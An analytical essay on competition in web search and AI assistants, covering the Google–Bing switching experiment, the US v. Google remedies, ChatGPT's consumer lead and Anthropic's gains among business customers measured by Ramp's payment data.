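Google has about 90% of the world's web search market, even though its rivals are free and one click away. Someone who switches search engines has almost nothing to convert, unlike a team that changes programming language and has to convert its code. Google says people stay because it is better. The US government says Google protected its position by paying browser and phone companies to make it the default, the option a user gets without choosing.

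There is less dispute about how Google got ahead. It entered the market in the 1990s, when people already used AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, accepts that Google beat them with better results and a cleaner page, even though Vaheesan's employer backed the government's case. So the market did once switch to a better newcomer, but it is harder to tell how much of Google's share today still reflects its quality.

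### Paying people to try Bing

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment on Google and Microsoft's Bing, which together have 93% of the US desktop market. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept it for two months. About 96% of them were Google users. Hardly anyone split their searches between search engines, and Google users made 98% of theirs on Google.

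The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Forced choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | 1.9% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made people choose as above | 22% in the last week |
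| Changed default | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 40% after four weeks |

Making users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.2 percentage points, from 0.7%. The effect was similarly small in Europe, where Google has had to show a choice screen on new Android phones and lost less than 2 percentage points of market share, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket.

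During the paid trial, Bing's share was 31% among people offered $1 to use it, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. When the payments stopped and people had to choose a search engine, 33% of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing. People who accept money to use Bing may be unusually open to it, so this doesn't mean that a third of all Google users would keep it. In a fairer comparison, which includes everyone who turned the money down, Bing's share in the last week was 22% in the paid-trial group and 2.5% in the forced-choice group, which faced the same choice without first being offered money to use Bing.

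Of those who kept Bing after the trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. For some people in the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, so that the worst links on each page came first. These people rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying Bing. They had apparently expected its normal results to be almost that bad.

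In the changed-default group, 81% took the $10. Among those who switched, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Of those still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

The results for Bing users were different. A forced choice raised Google's share of their searches from 3.8% to 18%, and after a paid trial of Google the share was about the same, at 16%. These users seem to have already known what Google was like. These results are less reliable because they come from only 65 people.

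### Quality, beliefs, inattention and switching costs

To separate the reasons for Google's share, Allcott and colleagues built a model of how people choose between a default search engine and its rival. Before anyone intervenes, the rival's share is:

rival's share = (1 − φ) × S(g − c)

Here φ is the share of users who never think about which engine they use, g is how much better users believe the rival is (negative if they think it is worse), and c is the cost of switching. S(x) is the share of users whose personal taste for the default is worth less than x.

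The forced choice removes both φ and c from the formula, because people have to think about which search engine to use and get help with the settings. The paid trial does the same, and also replaces people's beliefs about Bing with what they have learned from using it. The changed default gives people experience of Bing too, but inattentive people stay on it, which is why Bing kept 40% of searches in this group and only 22% in the paid-trial group.

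The researchers estimate that 34% of users are permanently inattentive and that the switching cost is less than half a cent per two weeks. The median Chrome user who hasn't tried Bing would need to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks, which falls to $2.99 after trying it. Because many users are almost indifferent between the two engines, this 21-cent difference is enough to raise Bing's predicted share among Chrome users who choose actively from 2.7% to 18%.

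The model can then predict what would happen in the US desktop market if something changed.

| Change | Bing's predicted share | Effect on the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 11% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 20% | +$0.32 |
| Both of the above | 24% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome users see a choice screen | 12% | +$0.07 |
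| Bing becomes the default on every browser | 50% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 26% | +$0.06 |

The January 2026 version of *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* estimates that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if users were attentive, well informed and able to switch freely. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market. The version from a year earlier (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) put Bing's share under those conditions at 26% and the effect of the forced choice at 1.1 points.

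Better information and active choice do more together than separately. Many people use Google by default and would choose it anyway because they think Bing is worse, so removing only the default or changing only their opinion of Bing still leaves them a reason to stay.

Google's extra share does its own users little harm. Over 90% of the $5.92 gain would go to users of Edge, Microsoft's browser, many of whom are on Bing by default and would prefer Google. The average Chrome user would gain only 61 cents a year, because most of those who would switch to Bing only slightly prefer it. The model leaves out other possible harms from weak competition, such as higher advertising prices and less investment in better search.

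The experiment also can't fully separate quality from habit. A preference for Google may partly reflect years of using it, and two weeks may be too short to get used to another search engine. When the researchers allowed for slower learning, policies that expose people to Bing had larger effects. The sample was younger and better educated than the American public. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones.

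### Does more data make a better search engine?

Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case against Google, thought data played a large role in the company's dominance. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), he calls the loop between users and data a "flywheel" and says Google's default deals reinforced it by bringing the company more searches.

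Allcott and colleagues estimated the strength of this loop from Microsoft's records. They took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result for each over a year. Interest in a topic can fade for reasons unrelated to quality, so they counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing changing the top link.

More searches improved the results, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of searches for a term raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point, so the second thousand searches helped about as much as the second hundred. With all of Google's data, Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

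Users would probably respond little to an improvement of that size. Reversing Bing's results cut clicks on the top link by 15 points but reduced Bing's share by only about 3.4 points among people who had accepted the $10, though the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points. In the model, giving Google's data to Bing leaves Bing's market share at 11%, and the feedback from data adds only about 1% to the effect of other changes. The effect of sharing data remains small even if users respond to quality as strongly as the experiment allows.

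This is evidence against data feedback as the main reason for Google's lead over Bing, but Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. Their analysis covers only data on searches and clicks, not the cost of indexing the web, and it relies on new search terms, which may behave differently from common ones. Bing already has a lot of data. A newcomer with a thousandth of Google's data would be ten doublings behind Google, or about 5 percentage points behind on the same curve, so it might gain much more from shared data than Bing would.

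### What the court ordered

Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google had paid billions of dollars over more than a decade to be the default search engine on browsers and phones (Mehta, 2025, *United States v. Google LLC*), and the payments had reached $26 billion a year. Mehta found that Google's partners tended to renew these deals without seriously considering a rival.

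The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, show users a choice screen and stop paying for defaults altogether. Mehta refused all three demands, and he rejected the payment ban because it would have hurt the companies Google pays. The *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), dated 5 December, instead limits the terms of Google's deals and requires Google to help its competitors. The remedies run for six years (Badini, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, 2025).

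Google may still pay to be the default, but each deal can last at most a year, so that rivals get a regular chance to bid. It can't require a phone company to take Search or Chrome to get the Google Play app store or any other Google app. It must also give approved competitors part of its index of the web and some of the user data behind its rankings, at marginal cost. For five years, these competitors can also show Google's results, for up to 40% of their US searches in the first year and a declining share after that.

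If the experiment is right, sharing data will do little for Bing, and the choice screens Mehta rejected would also have had little effect. A ban on payments for defaults could have shifted far more of the market. But if Bing had become the default everywhere as a result, many people who strongly prefer Google would have stayed on Bing through inattention, which accounts for the loss of $73 a year in the table. In ProMarket, the researchers proposed banning dominant companies from buying defaults and then making users choose after they had tried a rival. The judgment has no such trial period, so it may do little to correct people's mistaken beliefs unless a rival outbids Google for a default.

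*The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to treat large and small companies differently. In this analysis, a dominant company's default usually harms consumers and discourages entry when it covers a large share of users, but a default that covers few users can encourage entry, particularly if it belongs to a company that is behind. Abolishing all defaults would therefore remove one way for a small rival to get people to try its product.

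### AI assistants and phones

The case began in 2020, before chatbots were serious competitors to search engines. By the time Mehta considered remedies, chatbots had become what he called a "formidable nascent threat". He therefore extended the limits on Google's contracts to its AI products, including the Gemini assistant, to stop Google from using its position in search to dominate the market for those products too.

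The rules cover AI products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function, so they exclude the AI features in Google Photos or Gmail. Google wanted looser terms for Gemini that would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker that did not also distribute Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in AI assistants, but Mehta rejected this because the aim was to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them. AI developers can also apply for Google's search data, and Mehta named OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the companies that should have no trouble keeping their approval.

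Google already has a deal with Samsung, the Gemini Commercial Agreement, to distribute its assistant. Mehta described it as a sign that the 2024 ruling was changing how Google wrote its contracts. Deals like this can continue within the one-year limit. Google may also pay Apple to make Gemini the default in Siri, Apple's voice assistant, or in the Safari browser. But it can't make the payment for one feature or device depend on Apple choosing Gemini for another, and Apple must remain free to promote rival assistants.

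The same applies to other phone makers. One of them could take Google's money to put Gemini on one model and make a smaller company's assistant the default on another. That would be the kind of narrow default Hovenkamp thinks can help a newcomer. It would also let people try an assistant they might never have looked for, and trying Bing was what changed minds about it.

These terms may not last, because both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the federal government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states that joined the case want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that without a ban, Google can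 "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Google wants the whole ruling overturned, arguing that it competed on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also complained to the trial court that the government is demanding remedies beyond those Mehta ordered. The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for oral arguments on the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

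## ChatGPT's lead among consumers, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google, the leader in search, responded in March 2023 with Bard, now called Gemini. Four years after its launch, ChatGPT is still the most popular AI assistant, though estimates of its market share range from under half to more than four-fifths.

### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Several companies had built conversational AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Google announced LaMDA, its model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app limited to a few set exercises, including a conversation about dogs. After ChatGPT's release, Google's managers told staff that the company had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did, because people expect Google's answers to be right.

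Other companies' experience gave some reason for caution. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users taught it to post racist messages. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and the chatbot soon began repeating conspiracy theories about the 2020 election. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took the demonstration down within days because the model made up facts.

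Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, trained the first version of its assistant Claude in the spring of 2022. It used Claude for safety research and did not release it until March 2023, partly to avoid speeding up the race to build more capable AI.

OpenAI was selling most of the technology behind ChatGPT before it launched. Developers had been paying to use its GPT-3 model since 2020, and by early 2022 OpenAI had trained a version to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI applied a similar method to a newer model and put the result on a free web page where anyone could type a question. OpenAI called it a research preview. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, about 57 million after a month and 100 million after two, according to Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*.

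### How much of the lead was timing?

ChatGPT was not the first chatbot open to the public, so being first can't fully explain its lead. BlenderBot 3 came out almost four months earlier. Character.AI, founded by two of LaMDA's developers, opened in September 2022, mainly for conversations with invented characters. ChatGPT beat these rivals largely because it was far more useful for everyday writing and coding.

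The models most likely to match ChatGPT were not available when it launched because Google and Anthropic had deliberately held them back. Either company could easily have decided otherwise, and the decisions depended more on how much risk each would accept than on how good its model was. To that extent, ChatGPT's opportunity was contingent. For Anthropic, giving up the chance to be first also had a downside for safety.

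ChatGPT's head start was short on the web and longer on phones. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, dates the Gemini and Claude websites to March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's. OpenAI released an iPhone app in May 2023, nine months before Google and a year before Anthropic, and Graphite estimates that 83% of AI assistant use takes place in apps. But Perplexity, an assistant that answers questions by searching the web, had apps for iPhone and Android two months before ChatGPT did, and it never came close to ChatGPT's popularity.

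Much of ChatGPT's audience also arrived after its main rivals had apps. Cohen and colleagues report that in the first quarter of 2025 its apps gained an average of 1.2 million daily users every day, or over 100 million in three months. Those people could have installed Gemini or Claude instead. The early lead probably still helped, because ChatGPT was the name most of them knew, and the Music Lab experiment showed that popularity affects what people try. But OpenAI also kept improving the product, and the usage figures can't separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of the early lead.

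### Measuring the lead in 2026

Estimates of ChatGPT's share differ mainly because market researchers count different things. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reports shares of assistant users from the research firm Sensor Tower. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) counts visits to websites. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives ChatGPT's share from Similarweb's autumn figures, and International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) gives Gemini's and Claude's. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers sessions (separate occasions of use) across six services. The first row below comes from Cohen and colleagues' study of seven phone apps.

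| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of phone apps | December 2025 | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Users of apps and websites | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits | May 2026 | About 53% | 27–28% | Nearly 9% |
| Website visits | Reported for autumn 2026 | 56.4% | About 25% | 11.7% |
| App sessions and website visits | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

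Suppose ten people each use ChatGPT twenty times a month, and four of them also use Gemini five times a month. ChatGPT reaches 100% of the group. Adding the two services' users together gives fourteen, and ChatGPT has 71% of that total. Counting sessions gives 220, and ChatGPT has 91% of them. Adding users double-counts the four people who use both services, while counting sessions gives the most weight to the heaviest users.

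Sensor Tower's figure for May comes from a method like the first. Its *State of Web 2026* (2026) explains that the measure removes duplicates within a brand, so a person who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts once. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini presumably counts once for each. If so, the proportion of assistant users who use ChatGPT is higher than 46.4%, and more than half may still have used it after its reported share fell below half.

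ChatGPT's users also spend more time with it. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports about 215 minutes a month per user for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the May shares gives ChatGPT about 71% of the total time spent on the three services, compared with 55% of their combined users. Its users open it more often too. In December 2025, 43.5% of the ChatGPT app's monthly users used it on a given day, compared with 19.5% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. ChatGPT therefore had about 70% of the three apps' monthly users but 86% of their daily users.

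The 81% figure may be somewhat high. A website visit lasts until the user has been inactive for half an hour, but app sessions follow no such rule, so several quick looks at a phone may count as separate sessions. In an earlier edition, Graphite also left out some apps for which it had too little data. None of the measures fully covers Gemini, which Google has also built into its search engine and office software.

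The companies' own totals are also hard to compare, because OpenAI reports about 1.2 billion users a week while Google reports more than a billion a month. A monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one.

### Did rivals take ChatGPT's users?

ChatGPT can lose share without losing users. Similarweb found that its share of web visits fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, while the number of its visits stayed roughly flat. If ChatGPT had 76 out of 100 visits at the start and still had 76 at the end, a 53% share means the total grew to about 143. Its rivals' visits would have grown from 24 to 67, and most of the increase went to Gemini.

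Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in phone apps by comparing the 30 days before and after fifteen model launches between May 2023 and December 2025. Total daily users rose every time, by an average of 13.7%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, for example, Claude's daily users doubled and ChatGPT's also rose. Cohen and colleagues concluded that launches seem to enlarge the market rather than move users from one company to another.

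Fifteen out of fifteen is weaker evidence than it sounds. The number of daily users more than tripled during the study, so it would probably have risen around most dates picked at random. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and the overlap between some of the periods they compared. The total also counts people once for each app they use, so it rises by one when a ChatGPT user starts opening Claude as well, even though nobody new has taken up AI. Downloads rose around only half of the launches, which suggests that some of the growth came from people using apps they already had.

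ChatGPT can also gain users overall while losing some it would otherwise have had. During the study, the number of daily app users rose from 122 million to 392 million, while ChatGPT's share of them fell from 89% to about 79%.

ChatGPT's lead faced a sharper test in early 2026, when OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined to work with the department. Many people deleted ChatGPT in protest. American uninstalls peaked at about three times their usual level in the week of 9 March, and Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, according to Huang. But Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's co-authors, says in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users stayed about level immediately afterwards, while Anthropic's rose sharply.

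ChatGPT has led in daily downloads since 6 March, though by a much smaller margin than before. So a company's conduct can move many consumers within days, and a service as big as ChatGPT can lose that many without shrinking much.

### How many people use more than one assistant?

A large user base would protect ChatGPT very little if most people used several assistants. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used a panel whose members let researchers record their web browsing. About half of them used AI chatbots, and about 40% of those used more than one. By comparison, hardly anyone in the experiment on Google and Bing split their searches between the two.

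Other estimates of how many people use more than one assistant vary widely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Among the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and just over half had used three or more. *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out* (Greider, 2026), an article that Sensor Tower wrote and sponsored, reports that only 6.4% of people with ChatGPT's app also have Claude's.

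The last figure covers only one pair of apps and misses anyone who uses Claude in a browser. The survey mostly reached enthusiasts, who are the most likely to try many services. The panel is probably the best guide to ordinary users, but it records browsing, so it may miss much of what people do in phone apps. About 60% of chatbot users in the panel stay with one service, which for most of them is likely to be ChatGPT.

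### Habit, memory and chat history

People who use only one assistant have little to lose by trying a second, since the main ones have free versions. Habit and brand are the most obvious reasons many don't. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 71.9% of ChatGPT's users said it was the first assistant they had used. Those users rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with a rival rated it 2.82.

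Awan and colleagues take this as a sign that people become attached to whichever assistant they try first. That may be right, but the two groups differed from the start. People who start with a less famous assistant may have needs that ChatGPT does not meet, and people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it before the survey. The second group also had only 39 people.

ChatGPT's lead does not seem to come from greater user satisfaction. Its average rating was 3.78, against 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant with a much smaller budget. When Awan and colleagues asked ChatGPT's paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, about 44% said they would keep their plan, 20% said they would move to a competitor, and the rest said they would downgrade or give up AI tools. The question was hypothetical and only 69 people answered it, but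 the results suggest that most subscribers' loyalty to ChatGPT depends on its price.

Saved memory could make ChatGPT harder to leave. Users have less to explain each time to an assistant that has stored details of their job, family and earlier projects, and they would have to repeat those details to a rival. Hagiu and Wright call this learning within a single user, and it acts as a switching cost. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the assistant draw on all of a user's past conversations.

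Memory can't explain how ChatGPT got ahead, because ChatGPT's lead was already large when the feature arrived. Memory was also still a weak reason to stay in late 2025. In the survey, better long-term memory was the second most common request, after image and video generation, and 10% of complaints were about assistants losing track of earlier instructions. But as memory improves, each month of use should make a person's main assistant harder to replace. Multi-homing protects against this lock-in less than usual, because the second assistant has access to only part of what the user does.

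People can already move some of this information. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Anthropic invites new users to ask their old assistant for a summary of the information it has about them and paste it into Claude. A summary should carry over basic facts and preferences fairly well, but it is less likely to preserve the details of a long project. A downloaded file of old chats is of little use unless the new assistant can search it.

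European law gives people the right to move data they have given one company to another, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company has drawn about them. Much of what makes an assistant's memory useful may be conclusions of this kind. No public study has yet measured how much this affects people's willingness to switch.

### Are chatbots different from social networks?

A person who quits a social network on their own loses touch with everyone who stays. Awan and colleagues argue that chatbot users face no comparable loss, so they can mix chatbots freely and no company can rely on lock-in. The market's history mostly supports the first part of this argument. In Arthur's model, the leader's share keeps rising after lock-in. But ChatGPT, which once had 89% of daily app users, then lost share for two years while the market grew.

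That alone doesn't prove there is no network effect. Betamax also lost an early lead, in a market where compatibility mattered a great deal, because JVC found better allies. Google has done something somewhat similar by putting Gemini on Android phones, which account for 87.4% of the Gemini app's users. Google's default deals, described above, may add to this. But Claude gained share without a phone operating system of its own, which would have been much harder if each user's benefit depended on how many others used the same assistant.

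Weaker feedbacks remain, such as word of mouth, which was the main reason people gave for choosing DeepSeek. This shows that users influence one another's choices even when they don't benefit from others choosing the same system. More users also give a developer more data. If the extra data had greatly improved quality, one would expect ChatGPT's users to be clearly the most satisfied, but the ratings were nearly equal. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

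Advertising may create a stronger feedback loop. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. A larger audience attracts more advertisers, whose money can pay for a better free service, which attracts more users. Google has long financed its search engine this way. Companies could also build a true network effect into assistants, for instance by letting groups of friends or colleagues share one, which would mean reconsidering the comparison with social networks.

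The evidence suggests that chatbots have so far lacked strong network effects. Other factors may still keep users with one assistant, since about 60% of the chatbot users in the browsing panel used only one.

### How secure is the lead?

ChatGPT's sessions began to rise again in July 2026 after being largely flat for a year, according to EconoTimes. Gemini's share of web visits has slipped from its mid-year peak, while Claude's has continued to grow.

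New assistants can gain users quickly but struggle to keep them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had grown from 1.6% to 15.2% of the app market in a year by one firm's estimate. Its growth then largely stalled. Even for Claude, which is doing well, more than half of the website's new users are no longer active after six months, although the share who are still active rose from 25% to 45%, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026).

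The rivals also grew while many people were choosing an assistant for the first time. Cohen and colleagues warn that the three leading companies may not be able to all keep growing once few new users remain. A challenger would then have to win people over from assistants they already use. Habit, and the information those assistants have stored about their users, would matter more than they have so far, and a design released in 2030 could face a harder market than Claude did in 2023.

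For now, an entrant can attract users without a large company's distribution. DeepSeek spread by word of mouth, and Claude gained users through its reputation among programmers and, later, a public dispute. But no rival has yet overtaken ChatGPT, and the two largest gains in 2026 went to companies with billions of dollars to spend. An unknown developer with a safer design therefore has a worse chance of succeeding than the number of successful entrants suggests.

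A small share of users can still bring in a useful income. In December 2025, Claude's app was earning about $28 a year per daily user, compared with $9 for ChatGPT and 60 cents for Gemini. Claude's app took in 61% more than Gemini's with about 4% as many users. These figures leave out what businesses pay Anthropic directly.

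## Business customers' move towards Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has done much better with businesses than with consumers. In April 2025, about 32% of the American firms in one large sample paid OpenAI and fewer than 8% paid Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). By October 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with 44.8% to OpenAI's 40.6%. OpenAI lost a four-to-one lead within 18 months, so firms can't have been very strongly tied to their first supplier.

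### What the Ramp AI Index counts

The firms in the sample all use Ramp, an American company that provides payment cards and software for paying bills. Ramp (2026) examines the card payments, invoices and bank transfers of more than 85,000 firms, including the seller's name and the items on each bill. A firm counts as an Anthropic customer in any month when it paid Anthropic any amount, and a firm that pays two suppliers counts once for each.

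A firm with one subscription therefore counts as much as a firm that spends millions, although spending is very uneven. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the company's prospectus, which 许 cites in *AI交易裂缝扩大*.

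The index doesn't count free tools or employees' personal accounts, and it undercounts Gemini's users. Only 4.7% of firms paid Google for AI in February 2026, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, but many more may use Gemini through Google's office software.

Many large companies don't use Ramp. *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reports that when Anthropic moved ahead, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI's big corporate projects "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp also counts invoices, but only those that pass through its own system. Ramp (2025) acknowledges the fair criticism that its customers may be keener on AI than other firms. The index is probably a better guide to changes among Ramp's customers than to Anthropic's or OpenAI's share of the American market.

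### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

The table uses VentureBeat's figures for April 2025 and Ramp's monthly posts after that. OpenAI's February figure, both March figures and the second pair for April are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp published.

| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Under 8% | About 32% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
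| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April 2026, new method | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May 2026 | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* announced the change of leader in April. A month later, Ramp revised its method to capture more of larger firms' spending, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. The revision added about seven points to OpenAI's April figure and four to Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI's complaint was partly right. Under the new method, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May. April's original figures also can't be compared directly with October's, because some of the apparent growth comes from better counting.

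OpenAI regained some ground over the summer. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported in late August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic. OpenAI's share of firms on Ramp had hardly moved by then, but it rose by 1.1 points in September, while Anthropic's rose by 0.2. In October Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points and OpenAI's stayed level. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), by Slash, another card company, found that Anthropic retook first place in spending from OpenAI that month.

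SpaceX's AI arm, which makes Grok, is now growing quickly too. The share of firms that were its customers rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. Kharazian thinks it could follow Anthropic's path, starting with a good coding product. It also has computing power that few new developers could match.

### Did firms switch?

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* used figures for January 2026 to test whether firms were dropping OpenAI for Anthropic. Kharazian reasoned that if they were, OpenAI should have been losing customers unusually fast. But each company was losing about 4% of its customers a month, and about 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI. Kharazian concluded that most of Anthropic's new customers already used OpenAI and were adding a second supplier.

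Firms could still have switched from OpenAI to Anthropic despite the equal churn rates, because OpenAI had more than twice as many customers to lose. If each company lost 4% of its customers in January, OpenAI lost about 1.5% of all firms in the sample and Anthropic lost 0.7%. Anthropic's share still rose by 2.8 points, so it must have signed up about 3.5% of all firms. Even if every firm that left OpenAI had gone straight to Anthropic, they would have made up less than half of Anthropic's new customers. By the same calculation, OpenAI signed up only about 0.6% of firms that month, so the two companies differed mainly in how many customers they attracted.

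Losing 4% of customers a month adds up to a lot over a year. If every customer is equally likely to cancel in any month, the proportion who cancel within twelve months is

1 − 0.96¹² = 0.387, or about 39%.

The cancellation rate among long-standing customers is probably lower, since customers tend to cancel soon after trying a product. Some firms that cancel will also come back. The few very large customers may behave differently, and they would barely affect a count of firms. Still, a company that has to replace up to two-fifths of its customers every year can't be relying on lock-in to keep most of them.

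Kharazian also considered the possibility that firms were only trying out a second supplier and would later settle on one. In that case the number paying both should have shrunk, but it appears to have grown. In January about 16% of firms paid both companies. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4%, yet only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both. Better counting may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. (Ramp's statement that 8% of firms paid both a year before January can't be right as it stands, since the same post says that only one firm in 25 then paid Anthropic.)

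Churn also doesn't count work that firms move between two suppliers they already pay. Developers usually pay for AI models by the token, a small piece of text. Among firms that track this spending through Ramp, Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% in the week ending 25 September to 60.5% in the week ending 23 October, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Single weeks can be unrepresentative, and over the whole of October OpenAI's revenue from tokens grew slightly faster than Anthropic's. But swings of this size suggest that firms can easily move work between suppliers.

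### Engineers and first-time buyers

A firm buying AI for the first time has no existing supplier to leave, so its choice is a good guide to what attracts customers. In early 2026 Anthropic won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for such firms, according to Ramp, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had been growing fastest. Axios reported that Anthropic was getting more than 73% of first-time buyers' spending.

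Coding is the most likely reason for the move. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, so a supplier that programmers like gets most of the money. Kharazian believes that engineers and other enthusiasts took to Anthropic early and then helped it spread through their firms. If so, each team that adopted Claude made the next more likely to try it. This feedback helped Anthropic even though the company was far behind in the market as a whole, because the early users were the people whose opinion of AI carried most weight with their colleagues.

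It also didn't prevent OpenAI from recovering. Kitson reports that Kharazian linked OpenAI's summer growth to the appeal of its latest products for developers. Kharazian's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI's share rose by 1.5 points in August 2025. If engineers respond this way to each new model, much of the competition is selection on quality as engineers judge it, though payment records can't show whether they judge correctly.

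### The dispute over military use

Many people associate Anthropic's rise with its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had been supplying the military since June 2024. Its contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept this wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from its systems, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the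 company a supply-chain risk. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

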